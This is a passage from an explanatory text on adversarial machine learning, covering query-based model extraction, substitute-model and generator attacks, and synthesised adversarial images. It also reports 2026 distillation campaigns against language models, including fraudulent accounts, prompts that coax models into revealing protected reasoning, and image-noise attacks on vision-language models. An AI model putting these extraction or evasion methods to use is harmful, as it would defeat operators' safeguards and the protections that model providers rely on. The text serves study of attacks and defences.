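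A classifier with more than two labels has more parameters, but each answer also contains more probabilities. On Amazon's service, the researchers needed only 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised the digits 0 to 9. They had trained these target models in their own accounts, so they did not attack anyone else's model.

Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to fit the copy by gradient descent, which can settle on parameters that differ slightly from the target's. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues found that 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. At five queries per parameter, as in the second case, a network with ten million parameters would take 50 million queries.

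Decision trees need another method. A tree sorts each input into a leaf by a series of tests and returns the same confidence value for everything in that leaf, so the value identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and a change in the value shows where one of the tests divides the inputs. On the BigML service, this took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another.

### Training a substitute from labels

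An attacker interested only in evasion can manage with less information. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed that the attacker sees only labels and has no large dataset. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of each image.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images, using any architecture that suits the task.
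4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving it in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to the second step. Repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Run a gradient attack on the finished substitute and send the results to the target.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{\tilde{y}}(x)\right)$$

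where $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, $F_{\tilde{y}}$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size. It resembles FGSM, but here the attacker wants an informative question. Where the substitute's output changes quickly, a further label from the target does most to correct its boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried images of random noise as queries, and the substitutes failed to learn from them.

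The researchers' first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data they uploaded. It returned only labels and was 94.97% accurate. One substitute, built from an initial set of 150 MNIST test images, was 81.20% accurate. A second, built from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate. FGSM examples made on the first substitute fooled MetaMind's model in 84.24% of cases and those made on the second in 78.72%, so the second was nearly as useful to an attacker despite being less accurate and built without MNIST data.

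The number of queries doubles with each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues slowed this growth by extending only a random selection of images in later rounds. They also periodically reversed the direction of the step, which made the substitute match the hidden model more closely. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled.

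| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success because they cover all 10,000 test images, and each model already mislabelled about 8% of those without any attack. The attack's budget was also large, at 0.3 per pixel.

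### Why adversarial examples transfer, and when they don't

Papernot and colleagues attribute transferability to similar decision boundaries, and found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the target.

The logistic classifier from the previous section shows how closely the attacker's copy must match the target. An attacker who knew the signs of the target's 1,000 equally large weights could lower a score of +3 by 5, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. If the copy has the right sign for only 90% of the weights, 900 changes lower the score and 100 raise it, for a net fall of 4, and the label still flips. With 70% of the signs right, the net fall is 2 and the attack fails. Doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.2 doubles the fall to 4, and the attack succeeds. A copy can therefore be wrong about much of the target and still be useful, but the more errors it has, the larger the perturbation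 the attacker needs.

The experiments show the same dependence on the budget. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, about 22% of examples transferred at an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 and about 85% at 0.5. The substitute's accuracy mattered less. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%.

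Papernot and colleagues also say that the substitute's architecture has little effect, but their figures are less clear. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, a substitute with the target's exact architecture achieved 75.74%, while eight others ranged from about 43% to 66%. Removing the convolutional layers, which process an image in small patches, lowered the result most.

Adversarial training can stop most transferred attacks if the perturbations used in training are large enough. When Papernot and colleagues trained the target on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$, 1.31% of adversarial examples from the substitute fooled it at an attack $\epsilon$ of 0.3, and 10.30% did at 0.4. Training at 0.15 gave much weaker protection, with 38.54% succeeding at 0.3 and 71.25% at 0.4. All of these attacks took a single gradient step, so the model trained at 0.3 might still be vulnerable to PGD examples crafted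 on the same substitute.

FGSM run directly on the model trained at 0.15, with full knowledge of its parameters, succeeded in only 10.12% of cases at 0.3, about a quarter of the rate for examples from the substitute. This is gradient masking, and it doesn't protect against a black-box attacker, who uses the substitute's gradients and doesn't need the target's. Examples from an undefended substitute also got past defensive distillation at every setting tested.

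Targeted attacks transfer poorly because the two models must assign the same wrong label as well as have the boundary in the same place.

### Using a generator to find disagreements

Papernot and colleagues choose new queries by a fixed rule. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Imitation Attack*, instead train a generator to find inputs that the copy and the target label differently. The copy then learns the target's labels for those inputs, and the generator must find new disagreements.

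The arrangement resembles a GAN, with the target as referee. For a target with two labels, 0 and 1, the objective is

$$\max_G \min_C \; -y_T \log C(\hat{x}) - (1-y_T)\log(1 - C(\hat{x})), \qquad \hat{x} = x + G(x)$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $G(x)$ is the generator's change to it, $y_T$ is the target's label for the changed image, and $C(\hat{x})$ is the probability that the copy gives to label 1. If the target answers 1, the quantity is about 0.11 when the copy gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the copy gives it only 0.1. Training adjusts the copy to lower this quantity and the generator to raise it. A penalty keeps the generator's changes small, since the copy only has to be accurate where the attacker will later search.

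In this attack, the generator produces only the questions put to the target, not the input that finally fools it. Once the copy is ready, the attacker discards the generator and uses the copy to make ordinary perturbations. The attack therefore combines a generative method for obtaining information with a perturbation that deceives the target.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 using only the target's labels. They compared three sources of adversarial examples: the target's own gradients, a conventional substitute trained separately on the target's training data, and their imitation model. The table gives success rates on 500 images not used to train the imitation model.

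| Attack | Target's own gradients | Conventional substitute | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM, any wrong label | 98.96% | 47.27% | 97.06% |
| Iterative FGSM, chosen label | 67.82% | 14.38% | 62.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | 97.69% | 38.66% | 70.40% |
| Carlini-Wagner, chosen label | 68.60% | 20.78% | 45.43% |

Attacks built on the imitation model worked far better than those built on the conventional substitute, especially when the attacker wanted a particular label. The Carlini-Wagner attack still lost much of its strength, probably because it looks for the smallest change that works and so stops just past the copy's decision boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly different, the target may still classify the image correctly.

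The attacker needed about 1,800 queries for each of 9,500 training images, or 17.1 million in all. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues quote for Google in 2016, those queries would cost about $8,550. The attacker can then prepare any number of adversarial examples without another query, which isn't possible with Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump.

Because Zhou and colleagues start from real images, their attack still needs some data. DaST (2020), MAZE (2021) and data-free model extraction (2021) remove that requirement by having the generator make each query from a list of random numbers $z$:

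$$\min_C \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\, d\big(T(G(z)),\, C(G(z))\big) \right]$$

In this formula, $d$ measures how much the answers of the target $T$ and the copy $C$ differ. The generated images need not be recognizable to a person. Training the generator is the difficult part, because the attacker must know how the target's answer would change if the image changed slightly. MAZE and data-free model extraction estimate this with additional queries, much as ZOO does. Data-free model extraction produced a copy with 92% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its copy reached 99% of the target's accuracy after 2 million queries.

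### Copying a model for its own value

In 2026 the developers of large language models reported copying on a similar scale, though not for the purpose of evasion. They call this distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on valuable skills such as coding and using software tools. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which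 provided training data on the reasoning as well as the answer. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

In a campaign of this kind, the attacker wants a model that can do the same work as the target, and does not try to recover the target's parameters or match its mistakes. The attacker may well prefer a model that differs from the original in other respects. Anthropic suspects, for example, that DeepSeek used Claude's answers to train its own models to steer away from politically censored subjects.

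OpenAI made similar accusations. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in a February letter, the company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese firms were using third-party services to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes a campaign that began by early July and aimed at "protected reasoning", the model's internal working, which the company withholds from users. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce the hidden text, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

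Most of the evidence for who did this is not public. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI linked parts of the later campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI without offering hard evidence. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its report to argue for controls on chip exports, and Computer Weekly points out that the US developers are also widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. The evidence that mass querying happened is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much it contributed to a rival's model.

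### Giving less away in each answer

Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction still works against the obvious defence, which is to return only a label. Their label-only methods produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

In the two-feature model, the attacker spends the extra queries locating the boundary. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) get different labels, so the boundary must cross the line between them. The attacker can locate the crossing closely with about ten queries, using the same binary search as HopSkipJump. A second crossing, found between another pair of inputs, determines the whole boundary. The attacker still can't tell weights of 1 and −1 from weights of 2 and −2, because both give the same labels everywhere. This prevents the attacker from recovering the model's probabilities but hardly affects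 planning an evasion.

Rounding the scores is a milder version of the same defence. If the service rounds to one decimal place, the three queries return 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker calculates weights of about 0.85 and −0.85 and an offset of 0. The copy's probabilities are wrong, but its boundary is exactly right, partly because the example is symmetrical. In general, each rounded score limits the weighted sum to a range, and more queries narrow that range.

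Neither measure would have hindered Papernot and colleagues. MetaMind's service returned no scores, and they threw away the ones that Amazon's supplied.

Hiding a language model's reasoning is like hiding another model's scores. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test in which the company trained copies of one student model on different parts of another model's output. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries. Withholding the reasoning therefore reduces what an attacker gains from each query, unless the attacker can trick the model into revealing it.

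### Limiting and linking queries

A service can also restrict how many queries each customer makes. A limit of 1,000 a day would not hinder the extraction of a logistic model, and the 800-query attack on Amazon and Google would fit within one day. At that rate, the imitation attack's 17.1 million queries would take one account almost 47 years.

Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016 that colluding users could divide the queries among themselves, and the campaigns of 2026 did so on a large scale. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With that many accounts, 17.1 million queries would take less than a day under the same limit. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted average about 670 per account, which an ordinary busy customer might reach.

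The defender therefore has to recognise queries that belong together even when they come from different accounts. In attacks on image classifiers, many queries are slightly altered versions of one another, which a detector can look for. In the language-model campaigns, Anthropic found variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, along with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The operators adapted by mixing their prompts with unrelated customers' requests and replacing each banned account with a new one.

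The service's operator also has to detect the copying while it is under way. Once the attacker has built a substitute model, they can prepare attacks on it in private, and the service receives no more queries from them until they submit an adversarial example.

Later in 2026 both companies reported that stronger defences were working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%, based on what it calls early evidence. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that had learned to avoid its detectors would appear in these figures as a drop in harvested data.

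OpenAI tested its defences with automated, adaptive attackers that tried to make its models reveal protected reasoning. It reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. This test is stricter than counting blocked accounts, although OpenAI designed and ran it itself. Even at a 0.2% success rate, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, so the defence still depends on closing accounts before they can make that many attempts. OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

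## How is a second network trained to produce perturbations?

The evasion attacks in the previous section all ended with a new search on the copied model for every image. To avoid repeating that search, the attacker can train a second network, called a generator, that receives a real image and returns a small change to it. Each new image then takes only one pass through the generator.

PGD looks for the best change $\delta$ to a single image. Training a generator $G$ means looking for one set of parameters $\phi$ that does well on average over many images:

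$$\max_\phi \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta,\ x+G_\phi(x),\ y)\big], \qquad \|G_\phi(x)\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator produces a change for each image in a batch.
2. The attacker adds the changes to the images and runs the results through the target, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, as in PGD, and carries it back through the generator to $\phi$.
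4. The attacker moves $\phi$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.

The attacker therefore does the search in advance. But because the same network has to perturb every image, it may miss the best change for a particular one.

### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each wrong label $t$ that they wanted the target to give. Their loss has two parts:

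$$\min_\phi \sum_x \ \beta\, L_2\big(g_\phi(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g_\phi(x)),\ r(f(x),t)\big)$$

Here $g_\phi(x)$ is the altered image and $f(x)$ is the target's list of probabilities. The first part keeps the altered image close to the original. Without it, a network aiming for the label 7 could output a picture of an ordinary 7 every time. The second part stops the network from returning the image unchanged.

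The function $r$ specifies the probabilities that the attacker wants. It raises the probability of $t$ to 1.5 times the current highest probability and rescales the list to add up to 1. Suppose that, for an image of a 3, the target assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 3, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 7. If $t$ is 7, its value rises to 0.9, and rescaling gives 0.5 for 7, 0.33 for 3 and 0.17 for 8. The other labels keep their order, so the network has less to change than if it had to push the probability of 7 to 1.

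The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. On MNIST, lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the share of images for which one network produced the chosen label from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the digits less faithful to the originals. The loss penalizes large changes but sets no limit on their size, so these rates can't be compared directly with PGD results at a stated $\epsilon$.

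The altered digits usually failed to fool other models. One network succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained against, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against one that differed from the original classifier only in its random starting parameters. Baluja and Fischer then trained a network against three classifiers at once. It succeeded on 34.7% and 64.1% of images against the two classifiers left out of its training, compared with 15.7% and 28.9% for the first network.

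### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator. Their system, AdvGAN, has three networks: a generator that turns an image $x$ into a change $G(x)$, a discriminator $D$ that judges whether an image is real or altered, and the target. Hu and Tan had already used a GAN to disguise malware, but AdvGAN works on images. Its loss is

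$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

The generator tries to lower this total while the discriminator tries to raise it. Each term prevents a different failure:

- $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is low when the target gives $x+G(x)$ the label that the attacker wants. In the experiments it is a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss. Without this term the generator could output no change at all, since an unaltered image is perfectly realistic.
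- $\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x+G(x)))$ is the GAN objective, with altered images in place of invented ones. Without it, nothing would discourage a small change that looks out of place, such as grey specks in the blank margin around a digit.
- $\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$ is zero while the change is no longer than $c$ and grows beyond that. Without it, the generator could redraw the whole image.

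Xiao and colleagues tested simpler versions of the loss on MNIST under the same $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The full loss succeeded on 98.3% of images. Removing the discriminator reduced this to 91.1%. Then replacing the hinge with a penalty on every change, much as in Baluja and Fischer's loss, reduced it to 86.2%. The second drop makes sense, because a penalty on every change favors perturbations smaller than the budget allows. The reason a realism term helps to fool the target is less obvious.

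To test realism, the researchers altered 100 ImageNet-style photographs to make the Inception-v3 network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, and all 100 attacks succeeded. Paid online workers then saw each original and its altered version for two seconds. They picked the altered image as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. However, each pixel could change by only 0.01 at most, so the changes might have been invisible even without a discriminator.

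### When the attacker needs the target

The AdvGAN attacker needs the target's gradients during training but no access to the target afterwards, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box. The attack suits someone who can study a model for a while, for example on a device they have bought, and attack similar devices later. The setting still assumes a lot, because training requires the same access that a white-box attacker has.

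In the black-box setting, the attacker trains AdvGAN against a distilled copy of the target. A copy trained beforehand on ordinary images works badly because it may classify altered images differently from the target, and the generator then learns to exploit the copy's own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternate between training the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the target's responses to the generator's latest outputs. The table gives attack success rates.

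| Target | Copy made in advance | Copy updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The fixed copy may have done best against model C because the two had the same architecture. The attack still depends somewhat on transferability, though Xiao and colleagues say it doesn't. The generator learns from the copy's gradients, and its outputs have to work on a different model. The updates make the copy more accurate on the kinds of inputs the generator produces.

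### AdvGAN against defended models

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training. They assumed the attacker didn't know about the defence, so they trained each generator on an undefended model and tried its outputs on a defended one. On MNIST, 5.6% to 18.7% of AdvGAN's examples succeeded, compared with 1.6% to 9.0% for FGSM and 1.9% to 4.6% for a Carlini-Wagner-type optimisation attack. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN's success rate was 13.9% to 29.5%. AdvGAN had the highest rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the defences still stopped most of its examples.

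The AdvGAN paper's abstract reports first place in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". The challenge invited attacks on the robust digit classifier from Mądry's group, and the figure is that classifier's accuracy under AdvGAN's black-box attack, so a lower number is better for the attacker. The classifier misread the other 7.24% of digits, including any it would have misread without the attack.

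When trained with access to the classifier's gradients, AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for the optimisation attack and 93.66% for PGD. AdvGAN was the strongest attack in the comparison, but the classifier still labelled about nine in ten digits correctly.

### One perturbation for many images

A generator can also produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the target's label for most images the attacker adds it to. Once the attacker has stored the pattern, each attack takes one addition per pixel and doesn't require running a network.

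In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018) trained generators to produce universal perturbations from a fixed pattern of random numbers and image-dependent ones from the image itself. They multiplied each output by $\min(1, \epsilon/\|G\|_p)$, which shrinks any change that exceeds the budget and so sets a hard limit, unlike the penalties in the two losses above. They also tried adding a discriminator when training universal perturbations and found that it made the results worse, so AdvGAN's gain from a discriminator may not carry over to other designs.

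The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. With changes limited to 10 out of 255 brightness steps, a universal perturbation fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, on 83.7% of images. An earlier method, which builds the pattern by adding up changes made for individual images, reached 78.8%. When the attacker wanted every image to receive one particular label, universal perturbations succeeded on 52.0% of images and image-dependent ones on 89.1%, averaged over ten labels.

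On VGG-16, the image-dependent generator had a fooling rate of 80.8%, counting any wrong label as a success, slightly below the universal generator's rate. The best possible image-dependent generator would do at least as well as the universal one, because it could ignore the image and output the universal pattern, but training didn't find it. A search that starts afresh on each image doesn't depend on how well a generator was trained.

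*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to produce many different universal perturbations for the same target. The generator receives ten random numbers and returns a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps. The frozen target takes the place of a GAN's discriminator. One part of the loss lowers the target's confidence in its original label. The other increases the difference between the target's outputs when two different patterns are added to the same image. Without this second part, the generator might return nearly the same pattern for every set of random numbers, and a defender could learn to recognise it. NAG had a higher fooling rate than the earlier method in 33 of 36 comparisons across pairs of models.

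These generators learn from images like those that the target classifies. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, removed the need for such images when the attacker has the target's parameters. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent until the target assigned it to a chosen class with a confidence between 55% and 99%. The result, which they called a class impression, contains recognisable patterns from the class but doesn't look like a photograph. They trained the generator on ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

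Universal perturbations made this way fooled six ImageNet classifiers on about 76% of images on average. The earlier method, which used real images, reached about 85%, the best previous method without data about 57%, and random noise of the same size about 10%. The attacker doesn't need data but still needs white-box access, so the method doesn't help against a model behind a query service.

### What the training costs

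Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) claim in *CAG* that their generator is at least 500 times faster than PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used each attack to try to make a ResNet-18 classifier assign randomly chosen wrong labels to CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Images | Success rate | $L_2$ size of change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10,000 | 99.56% | 0.106 | 12 min 56 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,000 | 99.85% | 0.009 | More than 10 hours |
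| CAG | 10,000 | 97.29% | 0.100 | 1.44 s |

PGD took about 540 times as long as CAG, but CAG's time leaves out training. CAG trained for 500 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 25 million gradient computations through the target. PGD used at most 50 per image. By this count, an attacker could run PGD on at least 500,000 images with the gradient computations used to train the generator. The Carlini-Wagner attack was far slower than either, but its changes were less than a tenth as large.

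Training can take much less computation. Baluja and Fischer trained each of their ImageNet networks on only 128,000 images, which takes about as much computation as running 50-step PGD on 2,600 images. But they needed a separate network for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Phan and colleagues avoid this by giving their generator, CAG, the target label along with the image. They estimate that 1,000 separate generators would take about 30 gigabytes of storage, while CAG takes 222 megabytes.

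A generator saves little time over a fast search. AdvGAN made 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, while FGSM, which needs no training, took 0.06 seconds. A generator is most useful for altering images as they arrive, as in video, or for making millions of adversarial examples. For a handful of images, a search takes less computation and usually succeeds more often.

### Transfer to other models

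Adversarial examples from Baluja and Fischer's generators transferred poorly to other classifiers, but those from later generators transferred much better. Phan and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 examples on five classifiers not used in training. CAG produced the chosen wrong label in 83.78% of cases on average, compared with 37.99% for PGD and 7.85% for Carlini-Wagner. Randomly deleting 30% of each perturbation during training raised CAG's rate to 89.24%. CAG may transfer better because a perturbation that works on many images, even with parts missing, has to rely on features that several classifiers share.

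Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, improved transfer using CLIP, a public model trained on about 400 million captioned pictures to match images with text. For each training image, they drew a random sample of captions such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" and selected the one that CLIP scored as the worst fit. The generator then learned to change the image so that its internal representation in a classifier the attacker controls moved towards that caption and away from the original image.

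In one test, Aich and colleagues trained generators on Pascal VOC, a dataset of scenes with several objects, and attacked six ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers' average accuracy was 73.83% without an attack, 35.75% under the best earlier generator and 19.61% under GAMA. The abstract reports this gain of about 16 percentage points over the earlier generator. But when the researchers trained on another dataset, MS-COCO, with the same classifier, an earlier generator called TAP did slightly better than GAMA.

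Methods that search for a perturbation for each input have also improved. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 13 models and defences, including the ResNet-50 itself. Iterative FGSM succeeded in 27.7% of cases on average, while GRA, a newer search method, reached 67.9%. Comparing generators with plain PGD, as Phan and colleagues did, therefore makes generators look better than comparing them with current search methods would.

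Recent generators attack more varied targets. *NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron in a source model and tests the generators on 41 ImageNet classifiers, including transformers and hybrid designs. *AnyAttack* (2024) attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. It trains its generator first on LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images, and then for particular tasks. Its tests included commercial models from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies have since released newer models, on which the noise may work better or worse.

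The attacker may not have to train anything, because anyone can now download a generator that another group has trained. *VisInject* (2026) uses AnyAttack's published parameters without retraining them and describes each new photo as "essentially free". The user supplies a second image, and the generator turns it into noise intended to make the target model read the photo as that image. The generator has no built-in way to make the target model output a chosen sentence.

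### Why a defence for the whole budget still works

VisInject limits every pixel of the noise to 16/255 before adding it to the photo. The altered photo therefore lies in the $\epsilon$-ball around the original, meaning the set of all inputs within the budget. For any generator with such a limit,

$$J(\theta,\ x+G(x),\ y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

The right-hand side is the maximum that PGD searches for. If a defender can prove that no perturbation in the ball changes the label, then no generator confined to the ball can change it, however the attacker trained the generator. A generator changes how much computation an attack takes and when that computation happens, but not which perturbations the defender must guard against. The guarantee doesn't apply to generators with only a soft penalty on perturbation size, such as Baluja and Fischer's, unless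 the attacker clips their outputs to the ball.

Adversarial training with PGD has no such guarantee, but it works well against many generators. When Aich and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained this way, its accuracy stayed close to 45% under all five generators they tried, about the same as without an attack.

Training on the outputs of a single generator is much less effective. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, training the target on an equal mixture of clean images and one generator's examples reduced that generator's success rate from 75.28% to 62.51%. A new generator trained against the updated target brought the rate back up to 68.72%. Further rounds didn't make the target significantly more robust, because each one covered only the part of the ball that the latest generator had found.

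## How are adversarial inputs synthesised from scratch?

The generators in the previous section all modified real images. An attacker can instead generate the whole image and keep the results that people and the target model label differently. Without an original photograph, no perturbation budget or original label constrains the image, so the attacker needs another way to control what it shows.

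Song and colleagues synthesise adversarial inputs with a generator $g(z,y)$ that takes a latent code $z$ and a class $y$ and produces an example of that class. If the generator were perfect, $g(z,3)$ would be a legitimate 3 for every code, and the attacker would only have to find a code for which the target model predicts another class.

### The search over latent codes

The generator comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN, which adds a classifier that predicts the label of each real or generated image. Training pushes the generator to draw images that this classifier assigns to the requested class. The target plays no part in the training and comes in only when the search begins:

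1. Draw a random code $z^0$ and set $z = z^0$.
2. Generate the image $g(z,s)$, where $s$ is the class that people should see.
3. Compute a loss from the image, carry its gradient back through the target and the generator to $z$, and move $z$ a small step to lower the loss. Repeat the second and third steps 100 to 500 times.
4. Keep the image if the target gives it the wrong label $t$. Otherwise, start again from a new random code.

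The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(t \mid g(z,s)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(s \mid g(z,s))$$

Here $f(t \mid \cdot)$ is the target's probability for the wrong label, $c(s \mid \cdot)$ is the auxiliary classifier's probability for the intended class, and $m$ is the length of the code.

The first term falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label. With this term alone, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The second term prevents this by keeping the code near its random starting point. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an entry that moves from 0.50 to 0.58 adds nothing to the sum, while one that moves to 0.75 adds 0.15. This $\epsilon$ is a soft limit on changes to the code, not to pixels.

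The third term decreases when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended class. It helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the target make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume but do not test. They also set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so those searches relied only on the generator's training to produce the intended digit.

The attacker can also add a little noise to the finished image, giving $g(z,s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$. The tanh function keeps each pixel's change below $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, and the search adjusts $\tau$ along with $z$. Adding this noise makes perturbation attacks a special case of this method. When stored test images replace the generator's output, a very large $\lambda_1$ fixes the image, $\lambda_2 = 0$ removes the third term, and the search adjusts only the noise.

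Song and colleagues explain the attack's success the way Goodfellow's group explained FGSM. If the target's score is roughly linear in the code, small changes to all $m$ entries add up, and the total grows with $m$. They also argue that the target should fail before the generator does. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a long one and a classifier does the reverse, so a small change in the code should alter the picture less than it alters the target's answer. They prove such a bound only for random linear functions and conjecture that it holds for neural networks.

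*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) instead searches near the latent code of a real image. The real image's label is a guide to the generated image's true label but doesn't guarantee it, because a nearby code can produce a visibly different picture.

A search over codes also suits an attacker who can only query the target. ZOO needs 1,568 queries to estimate one full gradient over the pixels of an MNIST digit, but would need only 256 for a code of 128 numbers. Na, Ji and Kim's Latent-HSJA (2022) is a black-box attack of this type that uses a GAN and a limited number of queries.

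### Tests on certified and adversarially trained classifiers

In their main test, Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the label of a particular image. For each classifier, the researchers made 1,000 images of each digit, adding no noise and aiming for any wrong label.

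The classifiers mislabelled all of these images, because the search discards any they label correctly. Five crowd workers then labelled each image to check whether people saw the intended digit. They could also answer that it showed no valid digit, and the majority vote decided. On ordinary MNIST images, this procedure matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

| Classifier | Images whose intended digit people confirmed | Lowest rate for a digit | Highest rate for a digit | Most that any perturbation attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ could achieve |
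|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 86.6% | 48.3% (digit 1) | 96.8% (digit 8) | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | 57.3% (digit 1) | 96.3% (digit 8) | 5.8% |

The 5.8% cap is a share of all the images an attacker might start from, while the 88.8% figure is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier, so it doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten searches succeed. But it shows that the attack can supply thousands of readable digits that a certified classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues say that this does not break the certificate, since their attack falls under a different threat model.

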